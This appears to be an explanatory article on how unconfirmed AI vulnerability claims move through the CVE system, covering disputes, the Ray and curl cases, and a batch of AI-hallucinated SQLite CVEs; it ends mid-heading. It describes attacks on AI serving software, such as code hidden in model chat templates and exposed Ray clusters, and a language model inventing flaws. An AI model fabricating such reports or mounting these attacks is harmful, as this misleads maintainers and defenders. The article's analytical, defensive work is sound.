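# Unconfirmed reports of AI vulnerabilities: how they are recorded, graded and disclosed

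## What is an unconfirmed AI vulnerability report?

An unconfirmed AI vulnerability report is a claim that an AI system has a security or safety flaw, which neither the system's maker nor an independent party has verified. "Unconfirmed" describes only how much the claim has been checked, so the report may still be true. The flaw may be in how a model behaves, as when a chatbot gives one customer's data to another, or in the software around the model, as when the server hosting it runs an attacker's commands. People send some of these reports to a company, post some on social media, and submit others through channels that security professionals built for ordinary software. The best known of these channels is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) List, a public catalogue that dates from 1999 and gives each flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

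### From discovery to public record

A case from April 2026 shows the usual path. SGLang is an open-source program for running large language models on a server. Stuart Beck, the reporter (the person who tells others about a flaw), claimed that SGLang handled one part of a model file unsafely. Model files in the common GGUF format carry a "chat template", text that sets how the program lays out its input before the model processes it. SGLang passed that template to a templating engine, Jinja2, without a sandbox, which would stop a template from running its own Python code. An attacker could therefore publish a model with commands hidden in the template and wait for someone to load it. The next request to SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, would run those commands on the victim's machine.

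The supplier, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, was the SGLang project. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acted as coordinator between Beck and the project. A coordinator is an organisation that relays reports and tries to agree a publication date with both sides. CERT/CC got no answer from the maintainers. It reserved a CVE number on 7 April, and on 20 April it published an advisory and a record in the CVE List, the registry. In the advisory, CERT/CC explains the fault down to the name of the function and recommends a fix, but does not state that it ran the attack itself. The claim was therefore detailed and plausible but still unconfirmed when it was published.

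According to the timestamps in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took 36 minutes to add a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and a note that a proof of concept existed. Security companies then copied the entry into their own databases. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5760* repeats CERT/CC's description and credits the US National Vulnerability Database and MITRE, which manages the CVE List. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists the affected versions as those before 0.5.11, which implies that 0.5.11 fixed the vulnerability. By 29 April the CVE record also linked to a proposed code change in SGLang's repository. Wiz's version range and the proposed change both suggest that Beck was right, but Wiz is not the supplier, and a proposed change is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement from the maintainers.

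### The CVE List and the bodies around it

A CVE record consists of an identifier, a short description, at least one affected product, the type of weakness, and public references. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) write these records, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers covering their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams, bug bounty companies or, as with SGLang, coordinators. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a "Root" must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to act. A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" before it assigns an identifier, and the Program lets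 the CNA judge what is reasonable.

The CVE List is only partly a government database. MITRE, an American non-profit, houses the CVE Program's secretariat, and CISA sponsors the Program, according to MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*. A board approves the rules and can revoke a CNA's status. CNAs do most of the daily work, and CISA counted 453 of them in 2025. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, became a Root for European entities in November 2025. Although many organisations share the work, the funding remains concentrated. When MITRE's contract nearly ran out in April 2025, CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* attributed the problem to a lack of funding. CISA denied this and blamed contract administration.

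The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a separate catalogue run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST takes in every CVE record and adds severity scores and lists of affected products, which it calls enrichment. It used to aim to enrich every record, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in one year, more than ever before, and still had a backlog. Since 15 April 2026, five days before the SGLang record appeared, NIST (2026) has prioritised records that meet certain criteria and labelled the rest "lowest priority". It has also stopped routinely adding a second severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and the two changes mean that outside analysts now review fewer records.

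Those scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack is difficult, and whether it needs an account or some action by a user. Other questions cover how badly the attack would damage confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether data and system remain correct) and availability (whether the service keeps running). For SGLang, CISA answered that the attack needed no action by a user, but according to CERT/CC, the victim must first download and load a malicious model. Changing that one answer would make the score 8.8. Both scores measure how bad the flaw would be if the claim were true, so an invented claim describing the same flaw would get the same score.

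### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differed in what they accepted. Part of the problem is vocabulary. A flaw, the broadest term, is any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives out instructions that its developer's rules forbid when a user rephrases the request as a poem, even though nobody has broken into anything.

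A vulnerability, in the CVE Program's sense, is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. SGLang's handling of chat templates meets this definition. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, and it needs no attacker. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vision system that mistakes red for green. This error is a nuisance in a supermarket checkout that sorts apples, but a hazard in a self-driving car. If the car then drives through a red light and hits a cyclist, that is an incident, which is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred.

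The boundaries between these terms are less firm than the examples suggest. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in almost the same words and distinguish them mainly by whether safety engineers or security professionals use the term. Bieringer and colleagues use "security incident" in a broader sense than the one used here, including events that only potentially endanger a system. The second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers any behaviour that lets someone violate a "security policy", and differs from the definition of a flaw by little more than the word "security". Whether a jailbreak (an input that makes a model produce forbidden output) is a vulnerability therefore depends largely on how one interprets "security".

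### Five conditions that look alike

A claim without a confirmation behind it may be in any of five conditions, and each one licenses a different conclusion.

A report may be unconfirmed simply because nobody else has checked it. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC published six more claims about SGLang from another reporter, Apoorv Dayal. One was that a remote attacker could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Attempts at coordination had failed and no patches existed. The maintainers had begun reworking SGLang's unsafe loading of certain data, which lends some support to the claims of that type. But the advisory gives no test results from anyone other than the reporter. That absence isn't evidence for or against the six claims.

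A report may also be unconfirmed because someone tried to reproduce the effect and failed. Suppose a researcher reports that a certain prompt makes a hosted chatbot reveal its confidential instructions, and the company's staff send the same prompt 20 times and get 20 refusals. With a language model, this is only weak evidence against the claim, because the effect may be rare or the company may have changed the model in the meantime.

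A dispute by the supplier is a different case, because the two sides may agree entirely about what the system does. Dayal's claim about model weights applies when the operator has configured no access keys. SGLang's maintainers could argue that running the program without keys on an open network is the operator's mistake, though they are not on record as having done so. The CVE Program warns in its rules that decisions about insecure default settings may attract more disputes than others. It has a procedure for handling disputes, and a record marked "disputed" stays public.

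A company may also refuse a report as out of scope. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's reward programme for AI flaws distinguishes four categories of prompt attack and accepts three; reports of content violations go to other channels. A refusal on these grounds does not mean that the attack fails, though reading it that way is probably the easiest mistake to make with these reports.

Finally, the report may be fabricated, even if the submitter doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, someone might ask a language model to find a vulnerability in SGLang and submit its answer, which describes a function that SGLang does not contain. A maintainer can search the code and dismiss that report. An invented transcript of a chatbot leaking private data is much harder to dismiss, because an outsider who tries the prompt and sees no leak can't tell whether the transcript is fake or the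 leak is real but rare.

### Why claims about AI are harder to confirm

Anyone can check Beck's claim mechanically, because CERT/CC listed the exact code revision. They can download it, load a malicious model, send a request and see whether the command runs. A claim about a model's behaviour seldom comes with such an exact test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can succeed once and fail on the next nine attempts. Bieringer and colleagues make the related point that attacks on AI may show up query by query, whereas a bug stays in the code until someone removes it. Testers therefore have to repeat a trial many times and count how often the attack succeeds.

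A hosted model can also change before a report is tested, because it runs on its supplier's machines and the supplier can replace it, edit its standing instructions or tighten a filter without telling anybody. A tester who then gets a refusal cannot know whether the report was wrong or the fault has gone. Most reporting forms make this worse by asking only for the model's name, while developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need its version, the route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location.

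Outsiders also cannot inspect the AI system itself. Bieringer and colleagues argue that the owner of conventional software can share the vulnerable part for inspection, even if the program is proprietary. AI companies withhold models and training data as trade secrets, and even with access it may be impossible to prove which of them caused a given behaviour. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the mechanism and demonstrating it on a public model. For example, if a particular string makes a private model repeat its training data, one can try the same technique on a public one. This method depends on identifying the mechanism correctly, and success on the public model shows that the mechanism is real, but not that the private model still has the fault.

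Sources also differ on what counts as an AI vulnerability, and so on what a tester would be confirming. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, want an AI vulnerability database to cover biases in training data. The CVE Program tells CNAs not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability, but community catalogues such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accept hazards as well. Bieringer and colleagues hold that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities of known kinds, so reports should record which ones attackers exploit. On that view, a bare claim that a model is open to manipulated inputs hardly needs confirming, and it is more useful to test whether a particular attack works against a particular system.

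Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that CVE and the NVD, designed for "static, code-based flaws", do not suit AI, and Bieringer and colleagues call the attempt to apply existing methods "doomed to fail". They have a strong case about model behaviour, but their conclusion is too sweeping for AI products as a whole. SGLang is an AI product, and its flaw entered the CVE List in 13 days without help from the supplier. Many flaws in AI systems are ordinary code flaws, which a tester can confirm in the usual way.

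### Reports about AI and reports by AI

AI systems can also write vulnerability reports. A language model can search a web browser or an operating system for bugs and write up what it finds, which produces a claim about conventional software rather than about an AI system. Such reports matter here because they enter the same queues as reports about AI systems. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVE records by 18 September 2026 and names Anthropic's model Claude Mythos among the causes of the faster pace. According to IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026), Madison Ficorilli, a security manager at the code-hosting company GitHub, told a conference audience that vulnerability reports on GitHub had risen 224% in three months compared with the previous three. She added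 that the quality of CVEs had fallen. Neither figure separates machine-written reports from human ones, so the share due to AI is unknown.

In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber said AI adds "noise as well as signal", because its reports look credible and someone has to sort through all of them. A report can also be both written by AI and about an AI system, since a language model can search SGLang for flaws as easily as it can search a browser. An AI-written report about a chatbot is hard to check both because the reporter may never have run the attack and because the chatbot may not answer the same way twice.

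## What happens when a CVE record is disputed?

A dispute is an objection to a CVE record, or to a CNA's refusal to create one. Anyone may raise a dispute, including the supplier, another security company or the person who reported the flaw. If the objection succeeds, the CNA that owns the record corrects or withdraws it. If the two sides can't agree, the record usually stays in the CVE List with a "disputed" tag and a note explaining the disagreement. The tag means that someone has a serious argument against the claim, not that the claim is false.

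The CVE Program expects such disagreements, and its rules make them likely by letting a CNA publish a record with little evidence.

### How much evidence a record needs

Under the version of the CVE Program's operational rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, a CNA should assign a CVE number when it has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. Each CNA decides what evidence is reasonable, so it may ask for a working proof of concept or a second tester's results, but it doesn't have to.

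MITRE's requirements show how low the bar for a CVE number can be. MITRE runs a "CNA of last resort", which mostly handles products whose supplier has no CNA. According to MITRE (2026), a person requesting a number must say what is affected, classify the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and not already in the CVE List. MITRE then assesses, "to the extent practical", whether the evidence is reasonable and the essential details are public. This only checks paperwork and plausibility, so a careless reporter with a convincing write-up may pass.

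Under the rules, a CNA that still has no clear answer after a reasonable effort in good faith should "err on the side of assignment". Suppose a reporter claims that a tool for building AI agents runs commands it finds in any document a user opens, and the maintainers reply that running commands is what the tool is for. An undecided CNA should give that claim a number. The CVE Program's reason is that a number lets people identify and discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. This preference is sensible for a catalogue of names, because defenders can contest a number assigned by mistake, but without a number they have no common way to refer to a real flaw. It also means that a CVE record is poor evidence that anyone was sure the issue was a vulnerability.

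Suppliers have more power to confirm a flaw than to deny one. Other CNAs should accept a supplier's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but the rules contain no matching instruction for denials. A denial may persuade a CNA or become the basis of a dispute, but it doesn't by itself keep a claim out of the List.

### The right of first refusal

A supplier that is also a CNA has one advantage, which is that it gets the first 72 hours to decide on a public flaw. If the decision then passes to a Root and the Root finds a vulnerability, the Root must have another CNA assign the CVE number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

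For a flaw that isn't yet public, the procedure depends on why the supplier refused to number it. If the supplier found no vulnerability, the requester has to open a dispute. If it agrees that the vulnerability exists but doesn't want to number it, the August 2026 rules make a dispute unnecessary. A requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign the number or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. Under the same rules, a CNA now gives up its first chance to assign a number if every way of requesting one comes with terms that restrict publication. An AI company that takes reports only through a confidential bounty programme, for example, could lose that chance.

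The 72 hours for assigning a CVE number should start only once somebody has decided that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives, according to the minutes of a January 2026 meeting (CVE Board, 2026). The Board was discussing a dispute in which a supplier's CNA had not at first regarded a report as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE and eventually published the record itself. The rules that followed in August don't spell out when the 72 hours start. A researcher who reports a flaw privately on Monday therefore has no firm right to a number on Thursday, because the supplier may still be deciding whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

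### Disputed records and rejected records

When a CVE record is disputed, it is tagged "disputed" but stays published and in use. The tag does not change the state of the CVE number, which is always reserved, published or rejected, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE. If a record is rejected, readers should stop using its number.

A CNA may reject a published record because it has concluded that no vulnerability exists, or for clerical reasons, such as having used the wrong number, numbered the same flaw twice or merged several records into one. It must also reject any number it reserved but never used. When it rejects a published record, it must explain why. Readers need that explanation to tell whether the CNA found no vulnerability or only made a clerical correction.

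The disputed tag must also come with an explanation, and members of the CVE Program must show both wherever they display the record. VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that is also a CNA, says it will quote or paraphrase the objector's reasons and reject a record that is entirely wrong. Companies outside the Program don't have to display the tag. Anyone may copy CVE data into a scanner, a tool that checks a customer's software against lists of known flaws, and an outside company can decide whether its scanner shows disputed records, hides them or drops the explanation.

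### The dispute procedure, step by step

The CVE Program (2022) set out its procedure and several grounds for a dispute in a policy dated 22 September 2022. A record may be inaccurate, or it may lack the information others need to recreate the flaw. Some records start out as disputed because everyone agrees that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability. According to the policy, a patch doesn't settle whether a bug is a vulnerability, since maintainers also fix bugs that have no effect on security.

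Under that version, a dispute went through these steps:

1. The objector sent written reasons to the CNA that owned the record, ideally with evidence such as an entry in an issue tracker, the product's security policy or an engineer's findings.
2. The CNA acknowledged the dispute in writing within three business days.
3. It consulted the people concerned, applied the operational rules and decided within five more business days. It could take longer if it told both sides. If the extension exceeded 15 business days, the objector could go to the Root, which then agreed a time frame with the CNA.
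4. If the CNA accepted the objection, it changed the record. If not, it told the objector in writing. An objector who was unhappy with either result could escalate.
5. The Root above the CNA repeated the process, followed if necessary by the Top-Level Root, the head of that branch of the Program. MITRE and CISA each run one.
6. The Council of Roots could then take the case or leave the Top-Level Root's decision in place. Either way, there was no further appeal.

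If an objection was upheld in this process but the CNA still wouldn't change its record, a CNA of last resort added the disputed tag and the reasons. The tag could therefore be used to overrule a CNA without deleting its record. Without extensions, each level took up to eight business days, so a dispute that passed through a CNA, a Root and a Top-Level Root should have ended within 24 business days, or about five weeks.

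Version 2.0 replaced this policy on 2 July 2025, a date that VulDB's *CNA Rules* also gives. In *CVE Announce* (2025), the CVE Program admitted that people had found the old process complex and opaque, "often feeling like a 'black box'". It said the new version had simpler procedures and clearer guidance, and it added "adjudicator", "escalation" and "CVE Record dispute" to its glossary. The announcement doesn't mention a new deadline or a change to the order of escalation. The 2022 time limits show what the Program originally considered reasonable, but they may no longer apply.

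### A dispute over a record that never existed

A dispute about curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, took much longer than five weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes it in *a CVE dispute* on daniel.haxx.se. A bug reporter found that curl could accept a security certificate it should have refused if the web address began with a dot. Such addresses don't work in the internet's normal naming system, so an attack would need several unlikely conditions at once. The curl project, which is its own CNA, fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE number, and the reporter appealed to MITRE.

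The curl project received MITRE's first message on 10 February 2026. Stenberg's team explained its decision and linked to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and received much the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after its first message, MITRE sided with curl and called its decision final. One slow case doesn't show how long disputes usually take, but the three requests for the same explanation fit the Board's complaint in January that handling disputes by email across several organisations was inefficient and made cases hard to track.

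Stenberg argues mainly that a negligible risk doesn't justify the work a CVE creates. He estimates that curl runs in about thirty billion installations, so each CVE means work for security teams around the world. MITRE calls a minimum level of risk like this a "bug bar" and can assign a CVE number over the objections of a CNA that uses one. In this case, MITRE agreed that there was no vulnerability at all, because an attack required local access and privileges. If curl had said that the vulnerability was real but too small to matter, its position would have been weaker, and under the August 2026 rules the reporter wouldn't have needed to win a dispute.

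Curl had also challenged a record itself, one that someone requested before the project became a CNA. According to an earlier post on daniel.haxx.se, the project, by then a CNA, asked MITRE to reject the record because it considered the flaw bogus. MITRE replied that the issue deserved a number. It also worried that if curl rejected the record, the reporter would probably dispute the rejection and confuse the public. A CNA can therefore have less power to withdraw a record in practice than the rules suggest, at least when the other side is persistent.

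### How often disputes happen

In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to head CISA's vulnerability response section, tried to count disputed and rejected records. A CVE record shows only its present contents, so one that a CNA disputed and later rejected looks like any other rejected record. But the CVE Program keeps its records in a public GitHub repository, which saves every past version. Beardsley wrote a script that went through those versions and noted whether a record had ever been published or tagged as disputed. He ran it for 2025 on 7 January 2026, and also published results for the two previous years. The percentages below are shares of all records with the given year in their CVE number.

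| Year in CVE number | All records | Still disputed | Rejected after publication, without a dispute | Rejected after a dispute | Rejected before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 (0.41%) | 69 (0.22%) | 17 (0.05%) | 517 (1.7%) |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 (0.27%) | 108 (0.28%) | 82 (0.21%) | 547 (1.4%) |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 (0.30%) | 85 (0.21%) | 18 (0.04%) | 1,545 (3.8%) |

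Beardsley writes that only 85 of the CVE records for 2025 were rejected after publication, but the true figure seems to be 103. His three groups of rejected records add up exactly to his total of 1,648, so the 85 can't include the 18 that CNAs rejected after a dispute. The correction makes little difference to his point. CNAs withdrew about one in 25 of the numbers they had published or reserved, and almost 94% of those withdrawn had never been published. CNAs probably reserved most of these and then found they didn't need them.

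Disputes seldom end in rejection. CNAs rejected 13% of the 138 records from 2025 that were either still tagged as disputed or had been rejected after a dispute. The rate was 12% for 2023 but 44% for 2024, mostly because CNAs rejected 82 disputed records from 2024, compared with 17 or 18 from each of the other two years. Beardsley calls 2024 the outlier but doesn't explain it. A single CNA rejecting a batch of bad records could have caused the jump, as could a change in how several CNAs handled objections. His totals don't separate records by CNA or reason, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

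The count also misses some disputes. It leaves out a record if a CNA settled the objection by correcting the record and removing the tag. It also leaves out objections that a CNA rejected without adding a tag, and disputes like curl's, in which no record ever existed. The newest records had also had less time to attract objections. A number assigned in December 2025 had been public for only a few weeks when Beardsley ran his script. The figures also don't show how many of the disputes concern AI products.

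Disputes are rare, but it is hard to say why. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that the dispute process may be so tedious that only very annoyed people use it. His numbers are consistent with both explanations. The curl dispute makes the second more credible, since a reporter had to wait more than four months for an answer.

### Ray: a disputed record and real attacks

CVE-2023-48022 is the best-known disputed record for an AI product. It concerns Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. In 2023 researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox and elsewhere reported that Ray didn't check who was submitting work to it, so anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run code on it.

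Anyscale didn't deny this. It replied that operators were supposed to run Ray only inside a tightly controlled network, as its documentation explained, and that it had left out an identity check by design. It fixed other flaws reported at about the same time, but not this one. The record has a disputed tag and summarises the company's position. The 2022 dispute policy describes almost exactly this situation, where a developer says its technology is "behaving as intended" and a researcher calls the behaviour a vulnerability.

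In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into internet-facing Ray clusters for about seven months, using them to mine cryptocurrency and gaining access to passwords and other sensitive data. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and blamed the disputed tag for part of the damage. It said many scanners didn't alert their users to the record, so teams running Ray didn't know they were exposed. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets operators check whether their clusters are open to the internet. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign that used the same flaw.

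The attacks showed that outsiders could run code on clusters that operators had exposed. But the dispute was about whether the fault lay in Ray or in how people set it up, and the attacks don't settle that. It is also unclear how much harm the tag did. By Oligo's own dates, the attacks began before the CVE record appeared in November 2023, so the tag can't have caused the first of them. Oligo also sells tools that detect attacks on running software, so it has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of ordinary scanners. Still, it describes a plausible failure, in which a scanner leaves out a record because the supplier disputes it, and users never see the supplier's warning to keep the product off the open internet.

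The current CVE rules wouldn't clearly settle the Ray dispute either. In the researchers' favour, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, but they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, which Anyscale could cite. Much would depend on whether people setting up Ray knew about the restriction, and the number of exposed clusters suggests that many didn't. The Program doesn't apply rule changes retroactively to published records, so nobody has to reopen the case.

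### Should a dispute stay open indefinitely?

The people who run the CVE Program think some disputes should persist. We Speak CVE's *CVE Record Disputes Explained*, a podcast episode with a member of MITRE's Top-Level Root team, covers why some do and why it is healthy for users to see them. Beardsley also reads the "disputed" tag as a sign that people disagree and that this is acceptable. In an earlier message to the CVE Board's mailing list, archived by MITRE (2017), a participant proposed flagging each disputed entry with the objector's name and a short reason, such as "crash only". Users who wanted to treat disputed entries differently could then do so, and everyone else could carry on.

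This approach worked fairly well for CVE-2023-42282, a flaw in a small JavaScript package called "ip". JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes the dispute. A researcher reported that the package could confuse public and private internet addresses, and the record initially rated this as critical. The maintainer thought the danger "rather dubious" because programs would normally get the address from the operating system, not from a stranger. Other developers then gave examples of software that did accept addresses from strangers. Someone who reads both sides learns to check where their own program gets its addresses. A verdict of "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" would have been less useful because the right answer depends on the program.

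But few people see a CVE record in this form. JFrog, which sells security tools, points out that scanners pick up a new record and show thousands of developers a red "critical" warning even when the maintainer contests it. Those developers then demand a fix. In this case, the maintainer archived the project, ending its maintenance. Oligo complained of the opposite problem with Ray, where scanners showed no warning. Both accounts can be true because each scanner company decides how to handle disputed records. In both cases, the user doesn't see the argument in the CVE record that was meant to help them.

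A permanent dispute therefore does leave many users without an answer, but that isn't a good reason to force a verdict in every case. Anyscale and the researchers agreed about what Ray did but disagreed about who was responsible for keeping strangers away from it, which no test could have decided. Rejecting the record would have hidden a real danger, and without the tag users would not have seen the most important instruction for avoiding it. It would be better if scanners displayed the explanation next to the warning, as the Program already requires its own members to do.

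A lasting tag is much harder to justify when the parties disagree about facts, such as whether an attack works, because somebody could test them. The 2022 policy nevertheless allowed a dispute wherever there was too little information to prove either side right, and it required adjudicators to weigh written reasons and apply the rules, not to test the product. The current rules also don't require the tag's explanation to state which sort of disagreement it records. Users would benefit from knowing this, because they may need to check their own settings if the supplier says the behaviour is intended, whereas the flaw may not exist if the supplier could not reproduce it.

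## Does an official listing mean that a flaw was verified?

An official listing does not mean that a flaw was verified. A CVE record shows that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) found somebody's claim plausible enough to assign it a number. The record may lack a "disputed" tag only because nobody has looked closely. A severity score from CISA or NIST adds less assurance than it seems to, because the scorer can work entirely from the written claim. In July 2026, a batch of invented flaws in SQLite got through all of these stages within days.

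### Invented flaws in SQLite

According to Security.NL's *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn*, SQLite is a database engine used in phones, browsers and televisions, and its developers count billions of installations. In late July, a new GitHub account called programmervuln published 55 advisories, each a short write-up of one alleged flaw. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the start of the affair to 27 July. Many of the advisories concerned SQLite, and others concerned the image library libraw and the audio decoder ESP32-audioI2S. Anyone can request a CVE number through MITRE's public form, and some of the advisories had CVE records within days.

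The SQLite advisories that outsiders later examined all alleged a "use-after-free", a bug in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a bug to run commands. The NVD soon showed scores of up to 9.8 for these records, and the scores in CISA's enrichment matched them. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave one of the records, CVE-2026-51302, the maximum score of 10.0, and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning about it.

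Doubts about the records surfaced almost at once. On the morning of 28 July, *Bug 2507902* (Nair, 2026) passed another one, CVE-2026-51298, to the people who package SQLite for Fedora, a free version of Linux. Less than five hours later one of them, Petr Khartskhaev, closed the ticket and called this record and CVE-2026-51296 "completely bogus reports". The next day SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, warned users on the project's forum that there were many dozens of such records and that a random sample had not turned up a valid one (*Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp, 2026).

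On 30 July Afek Berger of the security company JFrog published tests of six advisories in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (2026). Berger also noticed that Red Hat had just cut its score for CVE-2026-51302 from 10.0 to 7.6. The correction was odd because 7.6 still counts as "high" and a flaw that doesn't exist has no severity. Red Hat's staff may have reconsidered how bad the flaw would be without asking whether it existed. The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, told a security mailing list that on 31 July MITRE "seems to have rejected the whole lot". The Dutch centre also withdrew its warning, explaining that a language model had hallucinated the CVE.

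Before the withdrawals, CVE-2026-51302 appeared in the CVE List, the NVD, CISA's data, Red Hat's tracker and a Dutch government warning. All five traced back to one page on GitHub, so they were not independent confirmations of the flaw.

### How JFrog tested the claims

Berger's team downloaded SQLite's official source code in the versions that the advisories named and compared each claim with the code. They built those versions in isolated containers so that nothing else on the machine could affect the result. They ran every proof of concept exactly as the advisory gave it, using AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. They also checked the product and version details in the public databases. None of the six proofs of concept caused a crash or a memory error.

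CVE-2026-51302 reported a flaw in a function called exprComputeOperands() in SQLite 3.41.0, but SQLite's developers only added that function in the middle of 2025, years after version 3.41.0 came out. The advisory also listed a second function as freeing memory too early, but that function only puts numbered slots back on a list for reuse and doesn't free any memory.

For CVE-2026-51303, the advisory's author claimed that version 3.51.3 contained the fix. Berger compared that version with the previous one and found no change in the relevant file. For CVE-2026-51296, the advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the named version.

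The failed proofs of concept are the weaker part of this evidence, because three of them stopped at an input error before reaching the code in question and would have failed even if the bug were real. A missing line number also proves little if the reporter found a real flaw but named the wrong version. Khartskhaev checked for this by reading the code in the newest release, 3.53.4, where the cited lines do exist. Each time the function freed memory, it returned immediately, so it couldn't go on to use that memory. Together, Berger's tests and Khartskhaev's reading make the claim in CVE-2026-51296 very unlikely to be true.

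Both of them relied on public source code, which would have been no help against an invented chatbot transcript.

### Six tests and a claim about 55

Berger also writes that a broader audit of the account's 55 advisories found 54 complete fabrications and one real bug with unverified details. Berger gives much less evidence for this claim than for the six test results. The post includes no audit results beyond these totals and doesn't identify the real bug, and near the top Berger says only that JFrog "believe" the other advisories are fake. Khartskhaev refuted CVE-2026-51298, which isn't among Berger's six, so the two together gave detailed reasons for dismissing seven of the 55.

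News reports dropped the distinction. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* presents the larger figure as established. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* describes the other 49 advisories as claims about libraw and ESP32-audioI2S, which can't be right, because one of them, CVE-2026-51298, concerns SQLite. JFrog's figure may well be correct. MITRE's mass rejection is consistent with it but may not be independent evidence, because MITRE may have relied on JFrog's findings. If the rejected batch included the real bug, that bug lost its CVE number too.

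JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and it classified them as machine-written. Such detectors rely on style, and formulaic technical prose can look machine-made whoever writes it. The result JFrog illustrated came from a single file combining all the advisories, so it can't show that a machine wrote each one. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the flaws were real, because people use language models to find real bugs and to write them up.

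According to SQLite's release notes, as relayed by the blogger Vivian Voss, the project received a huge rush of AI-aided bug reports after version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026. Three patch releases followed, and the last of them mostly fixed bugs that AI had found. A maintainer who rejected every machine-written report would have rejected the reports of those bugs too. Hipp's advice to assume that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake made sense that week, but it would be a poor permanent rule.

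### MITRE's part in the case

Hipp complained that MITRE seems to accept CVEs from anyone "without any kind of validation", yet demands a lot of validation before withdrawing one. On 4 August he added that MITRE had not tried to contact SQLite's developers. He attributed the withdrawal to pressure from other organisations and said that MITRE ignored the SQLite project.

SQLite isn't a CNA, so it had no right to decide first whether the flaws deserved CVE numbers. When another forum member pointed Hipp to a guide on becoming one, he replied that he had enough process in his life already.

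Members of the forum disagreed about how much blame MITRE deserved. One compared it to a librarian who catalogues claims without vouching for them. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers itself, as an ordinary CNA, and so was responsible for the accuracy of the records and for contacting the supplier. The second view is more convincing because MITRE did more here than store somebody else's record. Coopersmith was gentler, writing that MITRE and most other CNAs that number flaws in other people's code work on an "honor system", trusting the requester to have checked the claim. They often lack the money and equipment to check it themselves.

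Neither MITRE nor CISA appears to have answered Hipp publicly. The closest thing to an official explanation came on 30 July, at an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), CISA's Daniel Larson said that CNAs of last resort may have to make decisions based on incomplete or immature technical information, and that they depend on suppliers for knowledge of the product. If they do depend on suppliers, asking SQLite's developers would have been an obvious step.

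In September CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data. CISA proposed counting how many records meet defined quality criteria and how often CNAs have to correct them after publication, but set no targets or deadlines, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Neither count would measure how many of the flaws anyone had reproduced.

Before the SQLite case, open-source developers were already collecting examples of false records in *bogus cves*, a 2024 GitHub thread, and complaining that CNAs validated claims only at a "cursory level".

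### What NVD enrichment checks

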